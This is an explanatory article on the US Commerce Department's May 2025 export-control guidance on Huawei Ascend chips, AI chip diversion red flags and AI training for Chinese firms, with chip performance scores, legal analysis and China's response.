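# The US guidance of May 2025 on Huawei's Ascend chips and AI chip diversion

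## The export rules and the Huawei chips before May 2025

On 13 May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced AI chips. The same day it issued three guidance documents. One warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips, which compete with Nvidia's AI chips, could violate US export controls. Another listed signs that a buyer of US-controlled chips might be passing them on to China, and the third covered the use of chips to train AI models on behalf of Chinese companies. The Huawei warning caused the dispute. BIS's press release at first said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, a phrase that Chen quoted in *Trump's new chip policy puts spotlight on Huawei's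 secretive Ascend AI chips*. Read literally, this meant that a Chinese company broke US law by using Ascend chips in a data centre in China. BIS reworded the release amid Chinese protests.

### How US law reaches a chip made in Asia

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology that have civilian uses or both civilian and military uses ("dual-use" items). They clearly cover a chip exported from the United States, but an Ascend chip may never enter the country. Huawei designs it in China, a factory in China or Taiwan makes it, and a customer in China installs it.

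US export rules can cover a foreign-made chip because of the tools used to design or make it. Under the foreign direct product rules, a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR if it is the "direct product" of certain controlled software or technology, or if it is made in a plant that is itself such a product or has a "major component" that is. BIS's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* (2024) defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. The EAR can therefore cover a chip designed with American software, or one made on a production line where a single essential machine derives from listed US technology.

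Whether an item subject to the EAR needs a licence depends on where it is going, what it will be used for and who is involved in the transaction.

Whether the advanced computing rule covers a powerful chip depends mainly on the destination. The rule applies when the parties know that the chip is bound for China or a number of other countries. It also applies when the recipient, anywhere in the world, has its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, which includes China. The rule also covers technology that such a company has developed for producing a chip, including the design files that Huawei sends to a factory. Sending the files to the factory and sending the finished chips back can therefore each require a US licence. The general ban on unlicensed dealings in these products, in BIS's *Part 736*, extends to transfers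 within a country, so a delivery from one Chinese company to another inside China can break it.

The Entity List names organisations that cannot receive specified items without a licence, and Huawei has been on it since 2019. Listing alone did not stop TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, from producing for Huawei. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS closed that gap in 2020 by extending the direct product rules to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. It did so through footnote 1 to the list, and it dates the footnote's licence requirement to a rule that took effect on 17 August 2020.

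Under footnote 1, a foreign-made item with the necessary link to US tools is subject to the EAR if the parties know that it will go into something a footnote 1 company makes, buys or orders, or if such a company takes part in the deal, for instance as purchaser or end user. Footnote 4 covers a separate set of companies and works the same way, except that the list of US inputs that count also includes encryption software and technology. Both footnotes apply regardless of a chip's performance, so a slow Huawei chip needs a licence just as a fast one does.

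### The performance threshold

The advanced computing rule depends on a chip's computing power, and the threshold is set in export control category 3A090. A "3A090 chip" is one that meets this threshold. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) first brought advanced AI chips under control. A second rule with the same main title, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), introduced the current measure, total processing performance. This is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 320 trillion 16-bit operations per second scores 320 × 16 = 5,120, which is above the threshold of 4,800. The score is calculated for each chip separately, regardless of how many chips a computer holds.

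Huawei's chips are hard to score because the company has never published chip-level specifications for the 910B, according to *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026). That paper instead uses a teardown estimate of roughly 400 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Researchers who work with the hardware have published their own figures. *MindVL* (2025) lists 400 and 376 for two Ascend cards, and *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) gives 376 for a 910B with 24 processing cores. *Ascend to Science* (2026), which compares the chip generations, reports a lower number for a 20-core version of the 910B.

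| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Score (× 16) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Ascend 910 | 256 | 4,096 | *Ascend to Science* |
| 910B, 20 cores | 294.9 | 4,718 | *Ascend to Science* |
| 910B, 24 cores | 376 | 6,016 | *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* |
| 910C, two dies of 378.9 each | 757.8 | 12,125 | *Ascend to Science* |

The 910C scores well above the 4,800 threshold. It consists of two dies (the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits) in one package, and either of them alone would score 6,062. The 24-core 910B is also above the threshold. The 20-core version is 82 points below it but may still fall under 3A090, because since 2023 BIS has also considered performance density, meaning processing power relative to the chip's area. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2023 changes were a response to chips that Nvidia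 had designed for China to fall below the earlier limits.

### How Huawei got its chips made

The original Ascend 910 came out in 2019. TSMC made its compute die until September 2020, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, and then the footnote 1 rule ended the arrangement. Huawei bought the 910 legally, which sets it apart from its successors, and Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* reported in May 2025 that companies could go on using it. That article dates the purchases to before Huawei joined the Entity List, but Huawei was already on the list in 2019, and it was the 2020 rule that cut off TSMC. The 910 also scores under 4,800, but because there is also a density test, its date of manufacture is the better argument that companies may use it.

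For the 910B, Huawei had to redesign the chip so that Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC) could make it. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes SMIC as basically the only Chinese firm potentially capable of manufacturing such chips. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the redesign and the move to domestic production took at least two years and brought only marginal improvements. The new chip had 20 or 24 cores, depending on the version, down from 32 in the original. CSET suggests that either SMIC's process produced too many defects for Huawei to switch on every core, or Huawei chose a smaller die to get more chips out of SMIC's limited capacity.

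Huawei also regained access to TSMC by using shell companies to hide that it was the real customer, and reportedly obtained about two million dies in 2024. Tom's Hardware wrote in May 2025 that Huawei had illegally acquired enough TSMC silicon for a million 910Cs, which matches that figure because each 910C uses two dies. Later estimates are higher. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the total above 2.9 million dies, and McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, gives nearly three million for 2023 and 2024 together.

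It is still unclear how many Ascend chips contain TSMC silicon and how many contain SMIC's. In its earlier article, Tom's Hardware described the 910B as a purely SMIC product. SemiAnalysis says the TSMC dies can be used in both the 910B and the 910C. It counts 507,000 Ascend units shipped in 2024, most of them 910Bs, but this total combines chips made by TSMC and SMIC. McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, says the number made and packaged in China is unknown and that TSMC may have made nearly all the Ascend chips.

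The legal case depends on whether TSMC or SMIC made the die. The violation is easy to describe if TSMC made it, because a foreign factory produced a chip for a footnote 1 company that had concealed its part in the order. The case over a SMIC die rests on an inference about which software and machines were used to produce it, and on nobody having had a licence.

*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) calls the two-die chip in Huawei's 384-chip computing system the "Ascend 910", while *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) calls the same chip the 910C. A reader who sees only "Ascend 910" in a technical paper could easily mistake it for the older chip that TSMC made lawfully.

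The 910D was not yet on sale in May 2025, when Tom's Hardware called it "upcoming", and seven months later McGuire still ranked the 910C as Huawei's best chip. Nobody outside Huawei could work out the 910D's score because no performance figure had been published, and there was no manufacturing history to examine because no units were on sale.

### General Prohibition 10 and the knowledge test

The rules described so far bind companies that export, re-export or transfer a chip, but not a customer who only runs one. General Prohibition 10 (GP10) can apply to that customer. If a person knows that a violation has occurred, is about to occur or is intended in connection with an item under the EAR, they may not sell, transfer, export, re-export, finance, order, buy, remove, conceal, store, use, lend, dispose of, transport, forward or "otherwise service" it, in whole or in part. No licence exception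 overrides the ban. Unlike General Prohibition 7, on support for weapons programmes, GP10 is not limited to "U.S. persons".

Whether someone has broken the rules then depends largely on what counts as knowledge. The EAR's definition includes "an awareness of a high probability", so certainty is not necessary, and BIS can infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of the facts. The test has been in the EAR since 1996. NYU Compliance & Enforcement, a legal blog, explains that it targets wilful blindness and sums it up as the question "What did you really think was happening?" The same standard has applied since 1988 under the US law against foreign bribery, where it covers companies that pay bribes through agents and deliberately avoid asking about them. A chip buyer who suspects an illegal origin and avoids checking is in much the same position.

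For years BIS used GP10 mostly to deal with exporters' past mistakes. Lichtenbaum (2025), a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, describes the usual pattern in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*. A company discovered that it had exported something without the necessary licence and reported itself to BIS. GP10 then barred it from further dealings with the item, such as repairing an exported machine, until BIS's Office of Export Enforcement granted a waiver. There was no doubt that the company knew of the violation, since it had disclosed it.

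After Russia invaded Ukraine, new rules required BIS's authorisation before an aircraft under the EAR could go to Russia, and later to Belarus. On 18 March 2022 BIS began publishing lists of commercial and private aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of the rules. In a notice that Lichtenbaum reproduces, BIS said that any form of service to these aircraft needed authorisation, and that anyone who provided it without authorisation, even inside Russia, risked jail, fines or the loss of export privileges. The purpose was to ground the planes, since an airliner cannot keep flying international routes if nobody abroad will service it. By its October 2023 update, BIS had identified hundreds of aircraft.

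The legal test stayed the same, but BIS was now supplying the knowledge it required. Once an aircraft appeared on a public list, a maintenance company could hardly deny awareness of a high probability that it had flown illegally. Lichtenbaum compares the lists to "is informed" letters, with which BIS tells a single company that it needs a licence, except that the lists notified a whole industry at once. The same method relies on less specific evidence when applied to chips, because each entry on the Russian lists was a particular aircraft that had made a particular journey, while a chip model covers hundreds of thousands of units, some with TSMC dies and some with SMIC dies.

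### The AI Diffusion Rule

The rule that BIS dropped on the same day instead targeted China's access to advanced chips and computing power through third countries. BIS had issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. It would have required licences worldwide for advanced AI chips and, for the first time, for the weights of the most advanced closed AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever has them can run the model.

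The Congressional Research Service describes three tiers of countries. The United States and 18 partners would have been exempt from licensing. Most of the world fell into a middle tier. For these countries, BIS would have presumed approval for data centres it had vetted in advance, and would have capped the total computing power that each company could place in each country. The last tier, which included China, Russia and North Korea, faced a presumption of denial.

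The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025 but gave companies time to prepare. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office, gives the main compliance date as 15 May 2025, and 15 January 2026 for some provisions. BIS made its announcement two days before the main compliance date.

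## What the three documents of 13 May 2025 said

BIS issued three documents with the announcement, ten pages in total. One covers chips designed by Chinese companies, such as Huawei's Ascend. BIS thinks the law was probably broken before an Ascend chip reached its first customer, so anyone who uses it later risks breaking the law too. The other two documents cover chips that US rules already control, such as Nvidia's. Sellers can often ship these abroad legally, so the concern is who ends up using them and for what.

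| Document | Chips concerned | Who needs to act | BIS's concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP10 guidance | Chinese-designed chips that meet the 3A090 threshold | Anyone who buys, uses or services them | Manufacture without US licences |
| Diversion guidance | US-controlled AI chips and servers | Sellers and exporters | Buyers who pass the chips on to China or rent them to Chinese firms |
| AI training statement | US-controlled AI chips and servers | Sellers, data-centre operators and "U.S. persons" | AI models for Chinese firms that serve weapons programmes or military intelligence |

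### The warning about Chinese-designed chips

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) is the document that names Huawei. It begins by referring to 3A090 chips "developed or produced" by companies from any Country Group D:5 country or Macau, which would include a chip that a European firm designed and SMIC made. Its legal reasoning, however, covers only chips from Chinese designers ("Chinese 3A090 chips"), whether they are made inside or outside China.

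BIS first says that such a chip is probably subject to the EAR, because its design, its factory's equipment, or both depend on US software or technology. BIS adds that a company listed under footnote 1 or 4 of the Entity List may have made, bought or ordered the chip, or taken part in the deal. There is little doubt about this for an Ascend chip, since it is Huawei's own and Huawei is a footnote 1 company.

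If the EAR covers the chip, BIS sees a "high probability" that its design and production required a licence, and it points to three places where one was needed:

1. when the designer sent the design files to the factory, even if both are in China;
2. when the factory sent the finished chips to the designer or to a seller;
3. whenever a footnote 1 or footnote 4 company took part in a transaction involving the chip's development or production.

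A Chinese designer that is not on the Entity List would still face the first two requirements. Huawei faces all three.

BIS concludes that, without those licences, the design or production probably involved at least one violation. Anyone who used the chip while aware of a high probability of a violation would breach GP10. BIS has now told "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad" that it thinks a violation is probable. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* (2025) describes this as BIS conferring its own knowledge on industry. Lichtenbaum agrees that the notice effectively satisfies the knowledge requirement.

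The guidance is worded a little more weakly than that. BIS says there is a "high probability" that the chips needed a licence, but only that a violation is "likely", and a chip could have needed a licence and had one. BIS issues the licences, so it would know whether it had granted any for these chips, but the guidance doesn't state that it never did. The guidance also says only that using the chips "risks violating" US export controls, which is milder than the press release's "anywhere in the world" line.

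In a footnote, BIS also quotes GP10 with an ellipsis in place of the words "has occurred". Those words matter for a finished chip because its violation is in the past. The main text has the full wording, so the slip probably makes no legal difference.

### The three named models

BIS lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as chips "subject to presumption of GP10 restrictions". It calls the list illustrative and says it will update it as needed. Leaving a Chinese chip off the list does not exempt it, because GP10 applies whenever someone knows of a violation. GP10 also applies to boards and servers as well as bare chips.

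The list settles some practical questions about scores. BIS names the 910B without distinguishing between versions, so the presumption covers the 20-core version despite its borderline score. Buyers also now know that BIS counts the unscored 910D as a 3A090 chip. BIS misspelled that entry as "Ascent 910D", which Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash* (2025) attributes to a clerical error.

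### What a buyer should ask, and what BIS will tolerate

BIS says that anyone who wants to do something with a Chinese 3A090 chip, and has no BIS authorisation of their own, should first ask the supplier to confirm that two other authorisations exist. One is for sending the production technology from the designer to the factory, and the other is for sending the chip from the factory to the designer or another supplier. A data-centre operator buying Ascend servers would therefore be asking about two transactions in which it took no part, between companies that have strong reasons not to discuss them.

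The check applies to chips already in operation as well as to new orders. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* (2025) says that data-centre companies that want to comply would have to stop using the chips until the supplier confirms the authorisation or BIS grants one. It also notes that GP10 covers financing and that BIS had warned banks about this in October 2024. A bank that finances an Ascend cluster could be in the same position as the company that runs it. The user does not need any American connection either. Crowell & Moring's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* observes that the only link to the United States is BIS's assertion about the tools behind the chip.

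The guidance contains no examples, but Lichtenbaum reports that BIS officials later gave some in meetings with industry groups, and these include companies that don't own the chips. A company would be exposed to enforcement if it exported a part knowing that someone else would build it into a server with a Chinese 3A090 chip. So would a company that supplied software updates for such a server, if the software supported the use of the chip, because the officials would regard that as servicing the chip. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, since a company that exports a cooling fan, for example, is arguably not using or servicing the chip, and the fan itself is not the subject of a violation. Lichtenbaum still advises US firms to find out whether their customers have these chips and to get the customers' confirmation that they comply with the EAR.

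BIS's guidance lists penalties including imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges, but gives no amounts. Miller & Chevalier warn that foreign companies using Huawei's chips, especially to train AI models, could also be added to the Entity List or have licence applications refused. Either could harm a cloud company that also buys from Nvidia more than a fine would.

BIS allows one exception, for anyone who obtains a Chinese 3A090 chip solely to analyse or evaluate it, for instance by destructive testing, to learn the technical capabilities of "an individual IC" (integrated circuit, or chip). A laboratory can therefore buy a 910C and take it apart, but a university that trains a language model on a rack of them and publishes how fast it ran would have trouble showing that it obtained them solely to evaluate an individual chip. BIS promises only not to take enforcement action in cases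 covered by the exception, and did not issue a licence for them.

### Signs that a US-controlled chip is on its way to China

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) covers diversion, in which a controlled chip reaches a user, use or place without the necessary licence. It does not mention Huawei. BIS is concerned about diversion because it believes that China uses such chips for faster military planning, electronic warfare and the design of nuclear and hypersonic weapons.

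The guidance lists 11 red flags, facts about a customer or an order that should make a seller investigate before going ahead. One is that the customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another is that the customer did receive some before then and its purchases have risen significantly since. In a boom, most customers fit one of these two descriptions, so a seller can conclude very little from either flag alone.

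Seven more concern addresses, ownership and line of business:

- a residential address, with an order too large for personal use;
- little or no presence online, or suspicious differences between the English and other versions of the company's website;
- an unknown delivery or installation address, or a headquarters or parent company that the seller cannot locate;
- a recipient with no obvious need for many AI chips, such as a freight forwarder or a mail centre;
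- an address shared with, or similar to, that of a party on a US government restriction list;
- an end user whose address is really a law office, virtual office or shipping company;
- a purchaser in a country for which the chips already require a licence.

Miller & Chevalier note that chip sellers will recognise many of these warning signs from earlier BIS guidance on simpler chips going to Russia and Iran. The last is hardly a warning sign, since a seller in that position needs a licence whatever it thinks of the customer.

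The remaining two flags are specific to AI computing. One arises when the destination data centre does not or cannot confirm that it has the power, cooling and space to run the chips, which may then be sent on to China. The other arises when a customer that rents out computing power ("Infrastructure as a Service", in BIS's terms) does not or cannot confirm that none of its users has its headquarters in China. Chinese companies could then use the chips remotely without the chips being moved.

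BIS pairs the flags with seven checks, which it recommends for new customers and for companies that rent out computing power, especially outside a group of mostly allied countries. The seller should:

1. look up when the customer was incorporated, with a date after October 2022 deserving attention;
2. trace its ownership for a parent in China, Macau or another D:5 country;
3. judge whether the order suits the customer's business and stated purpose;
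4. tell the customer, before any deal, that the chips are subject to the EAR and where they would need a licence;
5. obtain a certificate that identifies the parties and the end use, and that rules out weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence;
6. get a written statement from the data centre that the end user may operate there and that the site can run the servers, ideally backed by a visit or an independent audit;
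7. find out whether the site could run more than 10 megawatts of servers with advanced chips.

BIS wants extra scrutiny of data centres of 10 megawatts or more because one of them could give a Chinese company enough computing power to train large models. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, 10 megawatts can power roughly 7,100 chips. BIS does not forbid sales to such sites.

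Most of this is advice, but a senior BIS official told a panel that the agency would seek heavier penalties where red flags were present or where the exporter had not done adequate checks, according to WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025).

### An invented order

Suppose a cloud company founded in 2023 orders 4,000 accelerators (AI chips) for a 3-megawatt site in a country to which the seller could normally ship without a licence. At about 1.4 kilowatts each, the chips need about 5.6 megawatts. The site can run about 2,140 of them, which leaves about 1,860 without power.

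The history flag applies because a company that did not exist in October 2022 cannot have received chips before then. The founding date also needs attention under the first check. Any honest start-up would raise both concerns. The power shortfall is much more serious, since the data centre cannot truthfully confirm that it has the infrastructure for the order. Whether the rental flag applies depends on the company's answer about its users. The 10-megawatt threshold is irrelevant because the site and the entire order are both far below it.

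The seller should then ask where the other 1,860 chips are going. The company may be building a second hall, have another site, or want the chips delivered in stages as its power supply grows. BIS does not specify what proof to accept, but a contract with the electricity supplier would help. The seller can also ask for every installation address and send an auditor to inspect the sites. If the company plans to resell the surplus, BIS suggests asking for the next customer's name and address.

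The seller also needs the headquarters locations of the company and its ultimate parent, a copy of the company's business licence, and a signed end-use certificate. Because this customer rents out computing power, BIS also recommends an assurance that the company is not giving anyone access to the chips to train AI models for firms based in China, Macau or other D:5 countries. The customer should also promise to pass the EAR's requirements on to its own customers.

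If the company's answers are good, the sale can go ahead. BIS says a refusal to answer may itself be a red flag. A seller who shipped all 4,000 chips despite a refusal, and later learned that 1,860 of them were in Shenzhen, would find it hard to claim ignorance.

### Training AI models for Chinese companies

The cloud company could also install every chip where it had promised and rent them all to a firm in Beijing. For years BIS had held that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this view to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014.

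In the AI training statement, BIS (2025) presents its policy as an update to earlier advisory opinions, without specifying which. It does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Instead it sets out three situations in which someone may need a licence:

- A seller ships advanced AI chips to a company such as a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train AI models for a firm headquartered in China, Macau or another D:5 country.
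- A provider already has the chips, and a new user or a new use brings them into such training. BIS counts this change as a transfer within the country, so the chips do not have to move.
- A "U.S. person" provides support or does any kind of work, knowing that it will contribute to such training or may assist it.

In all three cases, the person must also know that the AI model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, or by an organisation involved in either. Training a shopping assistant for a Chinese retailer does not meet that condition.

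Morrison Foerster turn this into two questions for the seller. The first is whether someone will use the chips to train a model for a company based in China or another D:5 country. If so, that is a red flag, and the seller must investigate. The second is whether the seller, taking that red flag into account, knows that the model is for weapons or military intelligence. Awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge, and BIS warns companies not to "self-blind". BIS has also said that access to these chips for training "has the potential to enable" those uses. Miller & Chevalier think this may allow BIS to attribute knowledge to a company in some cases, and they call the policy a quiet expansion of the controls. But potential means much less than high probability, and a seller with a credible civilian customer and a record of its checks can reasonably argue that it did not know.

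The AI training statement covers only training, which BIS defines as feeding a model large quantities of data while algorithms evaluate and improve its output. WilmerHale describes the guidance as covering both training and inference, the running of a finished model, but inference does not appear in the statement.

The passage on the Entity List may worry foreign companies most. BIS warns that it may list foreign parties that act against US national security or foreign policy interests, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Its example is training models that "could support" weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence on behalf of Chinese companies. The licence requirement depends on what someone knew about a model's use, but under this warning it is enough that the model could be useful for those purposes, which is true of many capable models. A cloud company in Singapore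 might therefore need no licence to serve a Chinese customer and still lose its access to US chips for doing so.

BIS went further in November 2026 with a binding rule. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other D:5 countries. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but otherwise applies whether or not the customer has any connection to weapons or spying. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of more than 12 million, equivalent to about 990 chips with the 910C's score.

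## The changed press release and China's protest

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made a stronger claim about Huawei in its original press release than in the GP10 guidance. The release, quoted in Engadget's *President Biden's rule restricting US AI chip exports has been rescinded*, announced guidance that "using Huawei Ascend chips anywhere in the world violates US export controls". Within days BIS had replaced that line. The version now on its website, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), describes the guidance as "alerting industry to the risks" of advanced Chinese chips, including "specific Huawei Ascend chips".

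| Text | Date on it | BIS's wording on use of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Original press release | 12 May (PDF) | "anywhere in the world violates US export controls" |
| GP10 guidance | 13 May | "risks violating U.S. export controls" |
| Revised press release | 13 May (web page) | "alerting industry to the risks" |

The revised line also covers different chips. The original covered every Ascend chip, including the first 910, which was made lawfully. The revision covers advanced chips from any Chinese company, but only some Ascend models. BIS seems to have copied it from the guidance, which opens with almost the same sentence.

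BIS did not correct another inaccuracy in the release, which still announces a warning about using US chips for "training and inference" of Chinese AI models, although the AI training statement covers only training.

### Dating the change

The original release came out on Tuesday 13 May. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) appeared at 3:17 p.m. Washington time and attributed the line to a BIS statement from that day, so 12 May, the date on the PDF, is probably when BIS prepared it. The PDF also has "interference" where Bloomberg and Engadget quote "inference", which would fit an early draft. China's commerce ministry uses the 12 May date, according to MLex's *China slams US chip export rules as 'discriminatory,' demands immediate correction* (2025). Chinese state broadcaster CGTN's *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export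 guidance* (2025) gives 7 May, which matches only the PDF's file name.

BIS changed the text on the web page but kept the 13 May date and added no note about the revision. The best evidence of when it did so is a law firm's tracker, Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), which recorded an updated release on 16 May. BIS may have made the change slightly earlier if Akin did not notice it at once.

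There is no sign that BIS altered the guidance itself. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) quoted the "risks violating" wording on 15 May, a day before Akin recorded the new release. A November 2025 copy of the guidance has the same wording and still has the misspelling "Ascent 910D", which BIS would probably have corrected if it had edited the document. BIS could have made an unnoticed edit in the first two days, but the only known softening was in the press release.

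### From the Geneva truce to the complaint of 2 June

On 10 and 11 May, Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in Geneva, where they agreed to a 90-day truce in the trade war and to set up a channel for further talks. Bodeen (2025) reported in *China slams U.S. for ‘exacerbating the uncertainty’* that the United States would cut its new tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China would cut its own from 125% to 10%. BIS issued its guidance two days after the meeting ended.

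At the Chinese commerce ministry's regular briefing on 15 May, a state television reporter asked about the "anywhere in the world" claim. Spokesperson He Yongqian called the announcement "non-market, unilateral coercion" and urged the United States to correct it immediately (MOFCOM, 2025). The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian said China would never accept the US move (Li, 2025, *China Urges U.S. to Stop Undercutting Trade Talks with AI Chip Guidance*).

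On 19 May China's commerce ministry acknowledged that the press release had changed, but said that the "discriminatory nature and market-distorting essence of the guidance itself" had not. The guidance was indeed unchanged. The ministry also accused the United States of trying to interfere with Chinese companies' use of Chinese chips inside China.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi raised the complaint on 20 May in a meeting with the president of the Asia Society, an American non-profit. He called the US action an attempt to "comprehensively ban Chinese chips", according to Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War*. On 21 May the commerce ministry warned companies that anyone who carried out the US restrictions or helped to enforce them risked breaking Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*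 (Wang, 2025) quotes the ministry as saying that anyone who did so would "bear corresponding legal liabilities".

On 2 June the ministry complained that the United States had seriously violated the Geneva consensus by issuing the chip guidance, stopping sales of chip design software to China and planning to revoke Chinese students' visas. Three days earlier President Trump had accused China of having "TOTALLY VIOLATED" the same agreement.

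The Geneva talks gave China little basis for claiming that the US had broken a promise. The commitments that Greer and the ministry described concerned tariffs and China's retaliation, and the ministry did not point to any US promise about chips. China had a stronger argument that the timing of the guidance showed bad faith.

### Whether the protest caused the rewording

The order of events suggests that China's protest might have prompted the change to the press release. China protested publicly on 15 May, and Akin recorded the new text on 16 May. China also says it objected in private. The Star's *China accuses US of undermining trade talks with warnings against Huawei chips* (2025) reports the ministry's statement of 19 May that it had "negotiated and communicated with the US at all levels" through the channel set up in Geneva. In that statement, the ministry did not say when those contacts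 took place, or that the United States changed the release because of them.

No US official has explained the change. The Commerce Department and the White House did not immediately respond to questions for The Star's report. BIS did not respond to a request for comment for Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025).

BIS had its own reason to change the line, since the original misdescribed the guidance. But if BIS was checking the press release for accuracy, it should also have caught the word "inference". Of the two errors, BIS corrected only the one that had caused an international row, which makes outside pressure somewhat more likely. That pressure could equally have come from American lawyers or companies. The evidence that China's protest caused the change is circumstantial.

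### The arguments on each side

China's first objection is that the United States presumed a violation. A commerce ministry spokesperson said that the United States was trying to ban Chinese chips worldwide on the basis of this "so-called presumption of violation". BIS did not publish evidence about any particular chip. The United States answers with an inference about American tools, which is more convincing for the dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC by deception than for those made by SMIC.

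The two governments also disagree about jurisdiction, a dispute that better evidence about the chips would not settle. The United States bases its claim on its foreign direct product rules. China regards a Chinese company's use of a Chinese chip in China as outside US jurisdiction, and says the US measures violate international law.

China's charge of discrimination is partly right. BIS presumes a violation when a Chinese company designed the chip, but not when a European company designed a similar chip using the same tools. BIS could reply that the guidance only follows the underlying export rules, which already treat companies differently based on where they are headquartered. But China considers those rules discriminatory too.

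China argues on economic grounds that the guidance threatens global supply chains and deprives other countries of the right to develop advanced chips and AI, according to Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025). *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips* (Lim, 2025) suggests that buyers may have to choose between Nvidia and Huawei, and mentions Malaysia, where a deputy minister's office retracted remarks about using Ascend chips. Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffery Kessler said the US aims to share American AI with "trusted foreign countries" while keeping it from adversaries, but this would do little to reassure a country that cannot get enough American chips.

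Chinese analysts and executives also predicted that the restrictions would speed up the development of China's own hardware and software (Wang and Ma, 2025, *China vows to counter US curbs on AI chips*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has made a similar argument about US export controls, which have cost the company billions of dollars in sales. But the argument applies better to limits on Nvidia's exports than to a warning about Ascend. Chinese companies that can't buy Nvidia chips have to buy Huawei's, whereas customers who heeded the guidance would buy fewer Huawei chips.

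### The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law and the companies in between

Article 12 of China's 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law forbids any organisation or individual to "implement or assist in implementing" discriminatory restrictions that a foreign state imposes on Chinese citizens or organisations. Those harmed can sue in a Chinese court to stop the conduct and claim compensation. Regulations of March 2025 also allow government departments to summon offenders for interviews, order them to correct their behaviour and take other action. Huawei could therefore sue a customer that dropped its chips because of the guidance, and the government could also act against it.

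Geopolitechs points out that neither the law nor the regulations clearly define "implement or assist". A company might cancel an Ascend order because its project is late or because it fears BIS, and an outsider may be unable to tell which. A risk assessment might count as assistance, and so might a contract clause that requires suppliers to follow the US guidance.

A European manufacturer that runs Ascend servers in Shanghai and buys Nvidia chips for its other sites, for example, may break Chinese law if it complies with the guidance by no longer using the servers, and risks US penalties if it keeps using them. If it stops, the emails and legal memos that show BIS it was careful could become evidence against it in a Chinese court. Companies cannot apply for a waiver from the Chinese law, although they can under the European Union's blocking statute, which is also meant to counter foreign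 sanctions.

The company could argue in a US court that Chinese law had compelled it. US courts have sometimes accepted this defence, known as foreign sovereign compulsion, and an appeals court sided with Chinese vitamin C producers who said their government had required them to fix prices. Geopolitechs expects the defence to be much harder to use here, because the US government would invoke national security, on which courts tend to defer to it.

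Geopolitechs identified only one publicly reported case under Article 12. A Chinese company had built a floating oil storage and water treatment module for a European customer. The US Treasury then put the builder on a sanctions list over Russia, and the customer refused to pay nearly 100 million yuan. The builder sued in China, and the customer eventually obtained a US licence and paid. To resolve a dispute the same way, an Ascend user would need authorisation from BIS, the agency that issued the warning.

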